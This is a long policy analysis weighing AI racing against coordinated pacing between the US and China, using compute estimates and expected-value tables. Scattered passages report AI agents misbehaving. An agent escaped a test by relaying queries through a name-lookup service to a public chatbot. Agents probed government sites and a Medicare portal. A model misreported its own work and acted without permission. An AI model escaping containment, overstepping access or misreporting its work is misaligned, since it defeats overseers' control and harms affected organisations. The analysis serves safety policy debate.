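In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think disarmament is much harder with AI than with nuclear weapons, so arms control may not be a ready-made model for such a treaty. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but giving up frontier AI also means giving up new medicines, faster science and economic growth, because the same model can serve both soldiers and doctors. They therefore consider AI disarmament a "nonstarter".

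Their alternative relies on software costing almost nothing to copy. If the leader shares its best model, the follower catches up immediately and neither can dominate the other. But a country could promise to share and then hand over an inferior version. So they propose that the United States and China jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world, perhaps by combining the top talent of OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and each would receive its own version of every model. They would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a country with 10,000 times less computing power could run only 1/10,000 as many copies.

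The joint laboratory would still need verification, because it would reassure both countries only as long as it stayed ahead. Each would have to check that the other wasn't hiding a better laboratory. The leader would also have to give up a great deal. If the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, it would lose 45 percent of its supply in an equal split. Pooling the best researchers might also speed up progress, though the laboratory's managers would find it easier to slow down for safety if they had no serious rival.

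The objection about lost benefits is also weaker against pacing than against disarmament. Under a pacing agreement, hospitals keep the models they have and get better ones months or years later, so a country loses only the benefits those better models would have brought in the meantime.

Smaller forms of sharing could make that delay easier to accept. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that renounce nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the other members promise to help them with it. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to frontier models, medical discoveries or computing power to countries that accept inspections. This would probably appeal most to countries without frontier developers. China can already build models only months behind the best, so it would also expect a say in setting the pace.

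## What slowing down would buy and what it would cost

If a pacing agreement held, developers would have more time before AI reached dangerous levels. But everyone would wait longer for better AI, and the United States might give up some of its lead. Slowing down would be worthwhile only if people used the extra time well.

### What to do with extra time

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in slowing down. He favours it now because researchers can study serious failures in today's models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

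Nobody has established why the agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved as they did. With more time, researchers could retrain copies of the model, changing one part of the training each time, to see which change made the behaviour disappear. If each attempt took three weeks, they could make eight in six months.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) writes that safe development depends on progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how risky it is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. Holding back is useful mainly because it gives the other two time to catch up. Amodei adds that the public needs time to decide how it wants to use the technology.

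Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Lifland and his colleagues doubt that this would be enough, even if AI helps with alignment research. Dean and Larsen think the year that their cap on research compute might gain would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up a more durable policy. These views are partly compatible, since a year of good work could cut the risk substantially and still leave it far too high.

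The AI Futures Project points out that a fixed cap on the share of compute used for research gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak. Extra time would be more valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are greater and smarter AI systems could help with alignment, which is a reason to save some of the lead for then.

But a government that waits may miss its chance. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests that without a slowdown, superintelligence could arrive around early 2028. If the leading company then failed to solve alignment, avoiding a catastrophe would often require starting a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months.

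### What the United States could afford

The usual objection to slowing down is that the United States leads China by only a few months and can't give up that lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, replies that the more important American advantage is compute. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and China would need years to close that gap. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety.

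More compute speeds up research because a company can run more experiments and use more AI researchers at once. Each addition helps less, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. At that rate, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.87), so doubling it would take about four times the compute.

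By this rule, the American company could match its Chinese rival's research speed with 29 percent of its compute. With 57 percent, it would have twice the rival's research compute and work about 1.4 times as fast, and it could use the other 43 percent for safety, security and customers. If it slowed down until the rival caught up and then returned to full speed, it would gain 0.9 months on the rival every month and rebuild a seven-month lead in about eight months.

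Compute not spent on research could run AI workers throughout the economy and the armed forces. If China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine. If each spends half a unit on research, China has 0.5 units left and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. The United States could then assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still have more AI available for everything else.

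### Whether the compute advantage would hold

Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the United States has 77 percent of compute and China 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4 to one. The Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026) puts the ratio at roughly seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put it at ten to one a year earlier.

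The ratio of 17 also holds only if the United States needs to match Chinese research just once. But several American companies compete, and each needs its own research compute. The table shows how much compute the United States would have left for deployment, as a multiple of China's, if China spent half its compute on research.

| Source | American compute as a multiple of China's | Left for deployment if the US matches Chinese research once | Left if four US companies each match it |
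|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 6.4 | 12 times | 9 times |
| Hoover Institution | 7 | 13 times | 10 times |
| Parrack | 9 | 17 times | 14 times |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 | 19 times | 16 times |

The American advantage in deployment is large in every case, but the advantage in research is less secure because China could pool its compute. Suppose the United States had nine units of compute to China's one, and five American companies each had a fifth of the American total, or 1.8 units. If China put half its compute into one project, each American company could match it with 28 percent of its own. If China put in everything, each would need 56 percent. An American company could still keep up, but it would have much less compute left for safety.

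*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that concentrated compute matters more than a country's total. It judged that China had enough chips, if it pooled them, to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000, and possibly to keep pace as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But if current trends continue, a single frontier model could require millions of chips by 2030. Pooling is therefore a more serious threat in the next few years than it would be later.

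China may also have more chips than official policy allows. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is about a million chips. Estimates of the ratio may already include some of them. If uncounted chips raised China's total by half, a nine-to-one advantage would fall to six to one, and the 17-fold advantage in deployment to 11-fold.

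Future policy is uncertain too. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between using the controls as a bargaining tool and enforcing them robustly, and expects something in between. China can't easily make the chips that the controls block. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. The compute advantage therefore seems likely to last through a slowdown of a year or two, but it would be risky to count on it for a decade.

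Copying is a bigger problem for Parrack's argument. If American companies had done research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones and nobody had copied anything, the American lead would have grown by almost 11 months a year. Instead, it has stayed at roughly seven months. The American compute advantage may have been smaller at first, but copying is probably a large part of why the lead hasn't grown. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* explains that companies with little compute can stay competitive by using ideas that others paid to discover.

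This makes it doubtful that the United States could rebuild a lost lead in eight months, but it also means that China would slow down if American companies gave it less to copy. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, yet estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That implies China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of its current speed without new American work to learn from.

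Better security could help even more. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both warn that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they race to superhuman AI before they can protect it, China could steal it almost immediately. A company that slowed down and improved its security might therefore have a larger lead when it mattered, though a slower schedule doesn't guarantee that the company would spend the extra time on security.

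Some advocates of racing think a country that lost its lead could never regain it. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that self-improving AI could keep improving too fast for a country with weaker AI to catch up.

Whether this is right depends on how much a better model speeds up research. Suppose China took the lead and its better AI made its research 1.3 times as fast as American research with the same compute. An American company with a 1.9-fold advantage from compute could still catch up, but it would keep falling behind if China's AI made research more than 1.9 times as fast. The United States would have to speed up again well before that point, and to do that it would need to know what Chinese companies had built but not released.

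A country with a large lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken than a country with a small one. But in September 2026 President Trump cited the US lead as a reason not to slow down, saying the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

### Delays that haste has already caused

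A developer that moves too fast may have to stop anyway. OpenAI paused training for two weeks from late July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and announced stronger security in August. On 20 September another agent escaped during an information-search test. It had no internet access, but it could still reach a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent used this service to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training again and stopped running its most capable models. Condon reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

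Days later OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

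Parrack estimates that setbacks like these have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace might be little or no slower overall. The subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) expresses the same idea: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

This seems plausible for modest measures. If accidents stopped a developer's research for two months of every year, it could get as much done by working 17 percent more slowly without interruptions. But in Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share of compute it uses to improve capabilities from 66 to 20 percent, which would slow research by about 45 percent under the square-root rule. Preventing a few weeks of stoppages can't make up for a slowdown large enough to gain a year.

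A slower pace might not prevent the stoppages either. OpenAI's September escape happened after a two-week pause and a security overhaul meant to prevent such escapes. And not all of the lost time was wasted, since OpenAI's tests kept an unreliable model from the public.

Haste also harms people outside the company. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, and Parrack notes that some agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. A company deciding how fast to go has little reason to count all of these harms, but a government should.

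### Benefits that would arrive later

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year worldwide, so if a slowdown delayed a complete cure by a year, millions more people could die.

A year's delay in AI might delay new treatments by less than a year. New drugs usually need years of trials, and researchers could keep using existing models during the delay. If they already had more promising drugs than hospitals could test, a better model would do little to speed up a cure. But if finding a good drug were the slow part, treatment could arrive almost a year later.

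The economic cost could also be large. Suppose better AI would raise a country's growth from 2 to 5 percent a year. A one-year delay would make the economy about 3 percent smaller in every later year than it would have been without the delay. For an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, that is about $900 billion a year at the start.

Pacing would make up for some of this by freeing compute, so people could use much more of the existing AI while they waited longer for better AI. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers get 2.7 times as much compute. Monitoring for misuse and research that doesn't improve capabilities each grow by about the same factor.

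Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines the downside of delay. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would extend that to 1,400. Building it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is roughly 40.

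This compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it doesn't show that people should hurry. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent today and only people already alive count. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk below about 19.4 percent. A ten-year delay has to reduce it below about 14 percent. After about 30 years, even eliminating the risk wouldn't make up for the deaths during the delay.

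A delay of a year or two is easy to justify if researchers use the time well, but a delay of several decades is not. In Bostrom's models, the best strategy is often to move quickly to the brink of superintelligence, then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

How long a delay is worth accepting depends on whether future generations count equally. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by a single percentage point, because so many people could live in the future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should accept a much shorter delay.

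A slowdown might also last longer than anyone intended. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably frighten investors and cause an "AI winter", after which progress would be hard to restart. This worry applies less to pacing, because companies would still have products to sell and more compute to serve customers. But investors are also paying for the models they expect in future, so a long slowdown could still reduce investment.

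### Chips that pile up during a slowdown

If investment continued during an agreed slowdown, companies would keep buying chips that they weren't allowed to use for research. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder" because progress could be very fast once the agreement ended. Better algorithms could accumulate in the same way.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, uses 20 for research and agrees not to use more than that for research. If its total compute doubles every year, it has 800 units after three years. If the agreement then collapsed and the company put 66 percent of its compute into research, its research compute would jump from 20 units to 528, a 26-fold increase. By the square-root rule, research would suddenly go about five times as fast.

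The jump could be larger once AI systems did most of the research, because extra chips would then run the AI researchers as well as their experiments. Parrack expects a given amount of compute to speed up research more as AI improves. This would make America's advantage in chips more valuable, but also make a stockpile of chips more dangerous.

The worry that chips would pile up during a slowdown partly conflicts with the worry that a slowdown could cause an AI winter. If a slowdown frightened investors, companies would buy fewer chips and have less extra computing power to use when it ended. If investors stayed confident, progress would be easy to restart, but it might restart too fast.

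An agreement could reduce the danger by ending gradually. If the limit on research compute rose by 50% every three months, the 26-fold increase would take about two years. But this requires the parties to keep cooperating, and the most worrying case is that they stop. For that case, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both sides would presumably lose their chips if a deal collapsed. The group considers this proposal less important for a slowdown in one country, which would probably last only about a year.

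Governments could also limit the number of new chips. If the company's compute grew by 25 percent a year instead of doubling, its research compute would grow about sixfold over three years instead of 26-fold, and research would go about 2.5 times as fast. But the company would have only about a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had, which would leave much less for hospitals and other customers during the slowdown.

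## Choosing between racing, pacing and other strategies under uncertainty

Racing raises the chance of a catastrophe, and slowing down may let a rival take the lead. A government has to weigh these dangers without knowing how large either is. A short calculation helps show which beliefs would justify each choice, though it can't settle the matter.

### A simple comparison

Suppose the United States values its own win at 1, a rival's win at v and a catastrophe at 0. Let r be the chance of catastrophe, and q the chance that the United States wins if there is no catastrophe. The expected value of a policy is then (1 − r)(q + (1 − q)v). The table compares three policies using illustrative numbers.

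| Policy | q | r | Score if v = 0.5 | Score if v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 90% | 10% | 0.855 | 0.882 |
| Slowing alone | 70% | 5% | 0.808 | 0.893 |
| Coordinated pacing | 90% | 5% | 0.903 | 0.931 |

If v is 0.5, racing beats slowing alone, but only until racing's risk of catastrophe passes 15 percent. If v is 0.8, coming second matters less, and slowing alone does slightly better. The two policies tie when v is about 0.74.

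Coordinated pacing scores best in both columns because it combines the lead of a racing country with the safety of a slower one. These scores assume that the rival complies with the agreement. If cheating cut q to 70 percent, pacing would still beat racing at v = 0.5 as long as the chance of cheating was below 50 percent. If cheating also raised the risk back to 10 percent, the chance of cheating would have to be below about 35 percent.

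### The numbers people dispute

Estimates of r vary widely. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent for development at full speed and 25 percent as a cautious lower case. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. At 25 percent, racing scores 0.71 when v is 0.5, and slowing alone would score higher if it cut the risk below about 16 percent.

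The table also assumes that slowing alone halves the risk, which is probably too generous. Gan models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If all three accepted the limit on research that best served their joint interests, it would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent. If one company kept to that limit alone, its rivals would slow down only partly and the risk would fall to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction from the shared limit.

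If a country that slowed alone also got only 27 percent of the benefit, its risk in the table would be about 8.7 percent. Slowing alone would then score 0.776 or 0.859, worse than racing in both columns. This is an argument against slowing alone rather than against an agreement, though a short agreement may not be enough. When Gan allows the shared limit to delay progress by at most 12 months, the risk is still 47 percent.

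A country that slows down alone could make the world less safe. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a leading country and a follower that keeps racing. Capping the leader's monthly risk, or requiring a waiting period before its new AI models can help with research, lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the global risk. Both rules slow the leader late in the process, when AI systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's, so the result is less persuasive to anyone who thinks Chinese developers would be equally careful.

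People who favour safety rules often dispute the value of q instead, because they expect the rules to shrink the lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten estimated that safety testing would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, including staff, complexity and delay. If slowing alone reduced q only to 80 percent, it would tie with racing at v = 0.5. But testing a model costs much less than holding it back for six months, so the estimate supports light regulation more than it supports pacing.

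Racing may also raise q less than its advocates expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If that reduced q from 90 to 80 percent, racing would score 0.81 at v = 0.5, almost the same as slowing alone.

#### How bad it would be to lose

The value of v is partly a moral judgement. Roussel and colleagues score a safe victory as 1, a safe defeat as 0 and a catastrophe as −C. If the winner takes everything, their scale converts to this one through v = C/(1 + C). A v of 0.5 means that C is 1, so moving from defeat to catastrophe is no worse than moving from victory to defeat. A v of 0.8 means that C is 4, and a v of 0.9 means that C is 9. If the loser still shared some of the benefits, v would be higher for the same C. Anyone who puts C well above 9 should therefore find a v of 0.5 far too low.

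There is a case for a lower v. The forum post *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* argues that a future run by the Chinese Communist Party might give most beings reasonable welfare but miss far greater value from moral progress and liberal societies. But another post, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, notes that some people fear the United States could also use AI to entrench power. If they are right, the gap between an American and a Chinese win is smaller, and v should be higher.

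*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model that in effect sets v at 0, because it treats defeat by a rival and a catastrophe as equally bad. The paper concedes that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and adds that correcting the assumption could make racing more tempting. A higher v helps whichever policy carries the greater risk of coming second. In the table that policy is slowing alone, so the paper's point seems to contradict the table, but a higher v would help racing if an agreement protected a country from defeat and a race didn't.

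### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out the risk of war. If racing brought an extra 5.6 percent chance of a war as bad as a catastrophe, its advantage over slowing alone at v = 0.5 would disappear.

It also treats every American win as equally good. Suppose racing did enough harm at home to reduce the value of a win from 1 to 0.9, and slowing down avoided that harm. Racing would then score 0.774 at v = 0.5, less than slowing alone. RAND has run 26 games about severe economic disruption from AI. In *Infinite Potential*, Sytsma (2026) reports that the players considered what a country would need when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse. If those failures made one another worse, deducting 0.1 for harm at home would be far too little.

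Winning and disaster also come in degrees. A country might gain a larger share of the market without being able to dominate anyone, or suffer a disaster from which it could recover. The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees points out that a model with only two outcomes can still give the right answer if someone chooses the probabilities to match the expected values. Even then, two people could agree on q and mean very different things by winning.

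Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, rather than count as one more downside to weigh. National leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but they also have a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone, so they should make trade-offs for their own country only within that limit. If the limit were a 7 percent risk of catastrophe, a government could not race at a risk of 10 percent, however well racing scored.

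This view avoids having to assign a value to extinction, but someone must still choose the limit. A rival's actions could also leave a government with no option that meets the limit. If slowing down unilaterally left the risk at 8.7 percent, only an agreement would meet a limit of 7 percent, and that would require the rival's consent.

### RAND's five uncertainties

In September 2026 RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. It examines which unknown facts would change the best policy. Clark (2026) lists the paper's five main uncertainties in *Import AI 473*. The table follows RAND's reasoning and adds where racing and pacing fit.

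| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits? | Buy time and build defences, which favours pacing | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Build and deploy advanced AI, quickly or slowly | Restrain or suppress development, which favours a moratorium |
| Can people cooperate to restrain development? | Coordinated pacing or a negotiated moratorium becomes possible | Restraint requires coercion |
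| Can one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage? | Racing may make sense if the United States can keep the advantage | Nobody can dictate terms, so finishing first matters less |
| Can a state suppress domestic or rival AI programmes? | Threats against dangerous projects become credible | A reckless developer can carry on while others hold back |

Racing looks best if danger is distant, cooperation is impossible, and a decisive advantage is achievable and lasting. These conditions are hard to satisfy together, because the rapid AI self-improvement that could make an advantage decisive would also bring the danger closer.

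Pacing has a similar problem because it is most valuable if danger is close, but an agreement takes time to negotiate. But unlike the other uncertainties, the feasibility of restraint depends heavily on what governments do. A treaty that nobody can verify today might become practical after a few years of work on inspections.

Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers three disagreements: whether AI is heading towards superintelligence, how easily rivals can copy breakthroughs, and whether China is determined to win at the frontier. RAND's list doesn't include China's intentions as a separate item, although they matter a great deal for whether restraint is possible. Even five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, which is too many for a government to plan for separately.

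### Seven strategies

RAND describes seven basic strategies in three families.

| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress others |
| Coexistence | Co-Development | Lead a consortium, including China, that builds safe superintelligence with shared governance and pooled compute |
| Coexistence | Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, phased deployment, independent evaluation and the ability to recover from incidents |
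| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds |
| Denial | Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work above set thresholds and prevent foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary |
| Denial | Continuity of Society | Build scattered, self-sustaining settlements that could survive if everything else failed |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Let markets, competition and rapid improvement produce safety as a by-product |

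Racing can mean either of two of these strategies. A government pursuing Dominance wants to keep its rivals down, whereas a supporter of Acceleration may care little who wins and simply think that restricting AI is more dangerous than building it. Coordinated pacing doesn't exactly match any of the strategies. It includes the independent evaluation of Preparedness and needs the same verification as a Moratorium, but it lets development continue. RAND's Deterrence requires more of the United States than mutual assured AI malfunction does, because the United States would also have to stop its own most advanced work.

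Clark thinks current American policy is mostly Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. He co-founded Anthropic, which is campaigning for pacing, and he wrote this a week before the White House Accord. The Accord's voluntary audits move policy somewhat closer to Preparedness, but they don't slow AI development.

### Freedom of action

RAND doesn't recommend any of the seven. Since so much about the next few years is unknown, it wants the United States to keep the ability to choose among them, a strategy it calls Freedom of Action. This has four parts:

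- Invest in AI safety, protect people's control over their own lives, share the benefits of AI and prepare society for disruption.
- Track frontier systems and compute at home and abroad, develop ways to verify agreements, and train regulators.
- Overhaul national security institutions so that they can use AI and respond to it.
- Give citizens, companies and officials better information, and write emergency plans for a crisis.

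This approach helps because some preparations are useful under several strategies. A reliable way to monitor foreign compute would help enforce a moratorium, verify compliance with a pacing agreement or warn a racing government that it was about to lose its lead. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, had already compared six basic strategies and looked for "no-regret" steps that could begin immediately. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues argue that people need a way to coexist with AI and enough stability between rivals to build it. The first two parts of Freedom of Action closely match these aims.

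Some preparations conflict, however. Preparing to destroy Chinese data centres would keep Deterrence available to the United States but make China less willing to join a consortium. Keeping Dominance available means staying well ahead, which is hard to combine with a slowdown. A government therefore has to decide which options matter most.

### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller propose AGI Rideout, a strategy in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

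*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post, lists five assumptions that a sprint to AGI relies on and Rideout is meant to avoid: the United States will get there first, the benefits will come quickly, rivals won't attack beforehand, the advantage will last, and disruption at home will stay manageable. The post also describes two proposed agencies, one to monitor rivals' AI and one to respond to it quickly, and expresses doubt that new bureaucracies would speed anything up.

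In the earlier calculation, Rideout would mainly raise v by making second place less dangerous. Raising v from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 0.03 to the score for racing and about 0.09 to the score for slowing alone. Resilience therefore helps a country more if it slows down than if it races, even though Frelinger and Mueller don't call for a slowdown. Resilience could also reduce the danger of war, because a rival has less to gain from attacking an industry that can recover.

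Rideout does much less to prevent loss of control. According to the blog post, a country that rides out the transition may only delay its own irrelevance if AI improves itself fast enough. Resilience might even make an accident worse, since data centres that an enemy can't easily disable may also be hard to shut down if the AI inside them stops obeying.

Mazarr calls a closely related plan Resilient Equilibrium. It combines countries' promises not to attack each other's AI projects with better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He expects the dangers to come as a series of separate incidents, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on the power grid. That would give countries a chance to learn from each incident, which a sudden takeover would not.

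Freedom of Action includes much of this resilience but also prepares for agreements and competition. Rideout is easier to explain and to start because it doesn't require China's consent or a decision about how fast to go. Companies and local governments can also contribute to it. According to another RAND report, lasting advantage depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them.

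### Whether there is time to keep options open

RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) warned that events could force decisions on American leaders within the decade, or within the current presidential term. The time available now looks shorter. Patel reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nobody slows down.

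Suppose, for illustration, that the chance stayed at one in three every year. If the tools for verifying an agreement took one year to build, the probability that they would be ready in time would be 67 percent. It would be 44 percent if they took two years and 30 percent if they took three.

This lowers the value of preparing. At v = 0.5, pacing scores 0.0475 more than racing. If China had a 40 percent chance of accepting a deal once the tools existed, the tools would be worth 0.019. At a 44 percent chance of finishing them in time, the project would be worth about 0.008. Even that could justify a large budget, because a score of 1 stands for everything the country hopes to gain. The low value is therefore a poor reason to put off building the tools.

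An agreement can also become harder to keep over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a pause during which both countries keep adding compute. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years, it would need less than six months because it would have more chips. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so preventing cheating would take more monitoring. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

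If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. At twice the cost, the agreement wouldn't be worth starting. At the original cost, it could last 25.5 months if both countries also did matching, verified safety research. These figures are based on assumed payoffs and are not forecasts, but they show why work on verification needs to start before a crisis.

They also pose a problem for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Gan notes that its plan includes a five-year pause, almost twice as long as the longest of these limits. The plan would also let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and Gan finds that agreements between equals are harder to sustain because a cheater starts closer to winning. To address this, the plan would make all AI research public and threaten both sides with the loss of their compute.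 Slower growth in the number of chips should also help, because that growth shortens the time to respond.

Continuing at full speed can close off the option of slowing down later. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He argues that if these were stolen during an intelligence explosion, American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

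If dangerous AI is ten years away, a government can build monitoring systems and train inspectors while development continues, so Freedom of Action is a real alternative to both racing and pacing. If dangerous AI may be only a year away, a government that prepares without slowing development is in practice racing. That government would probably keep more options open by accepting a short delay to secure its models, as long as the delay was shorter than its lead.
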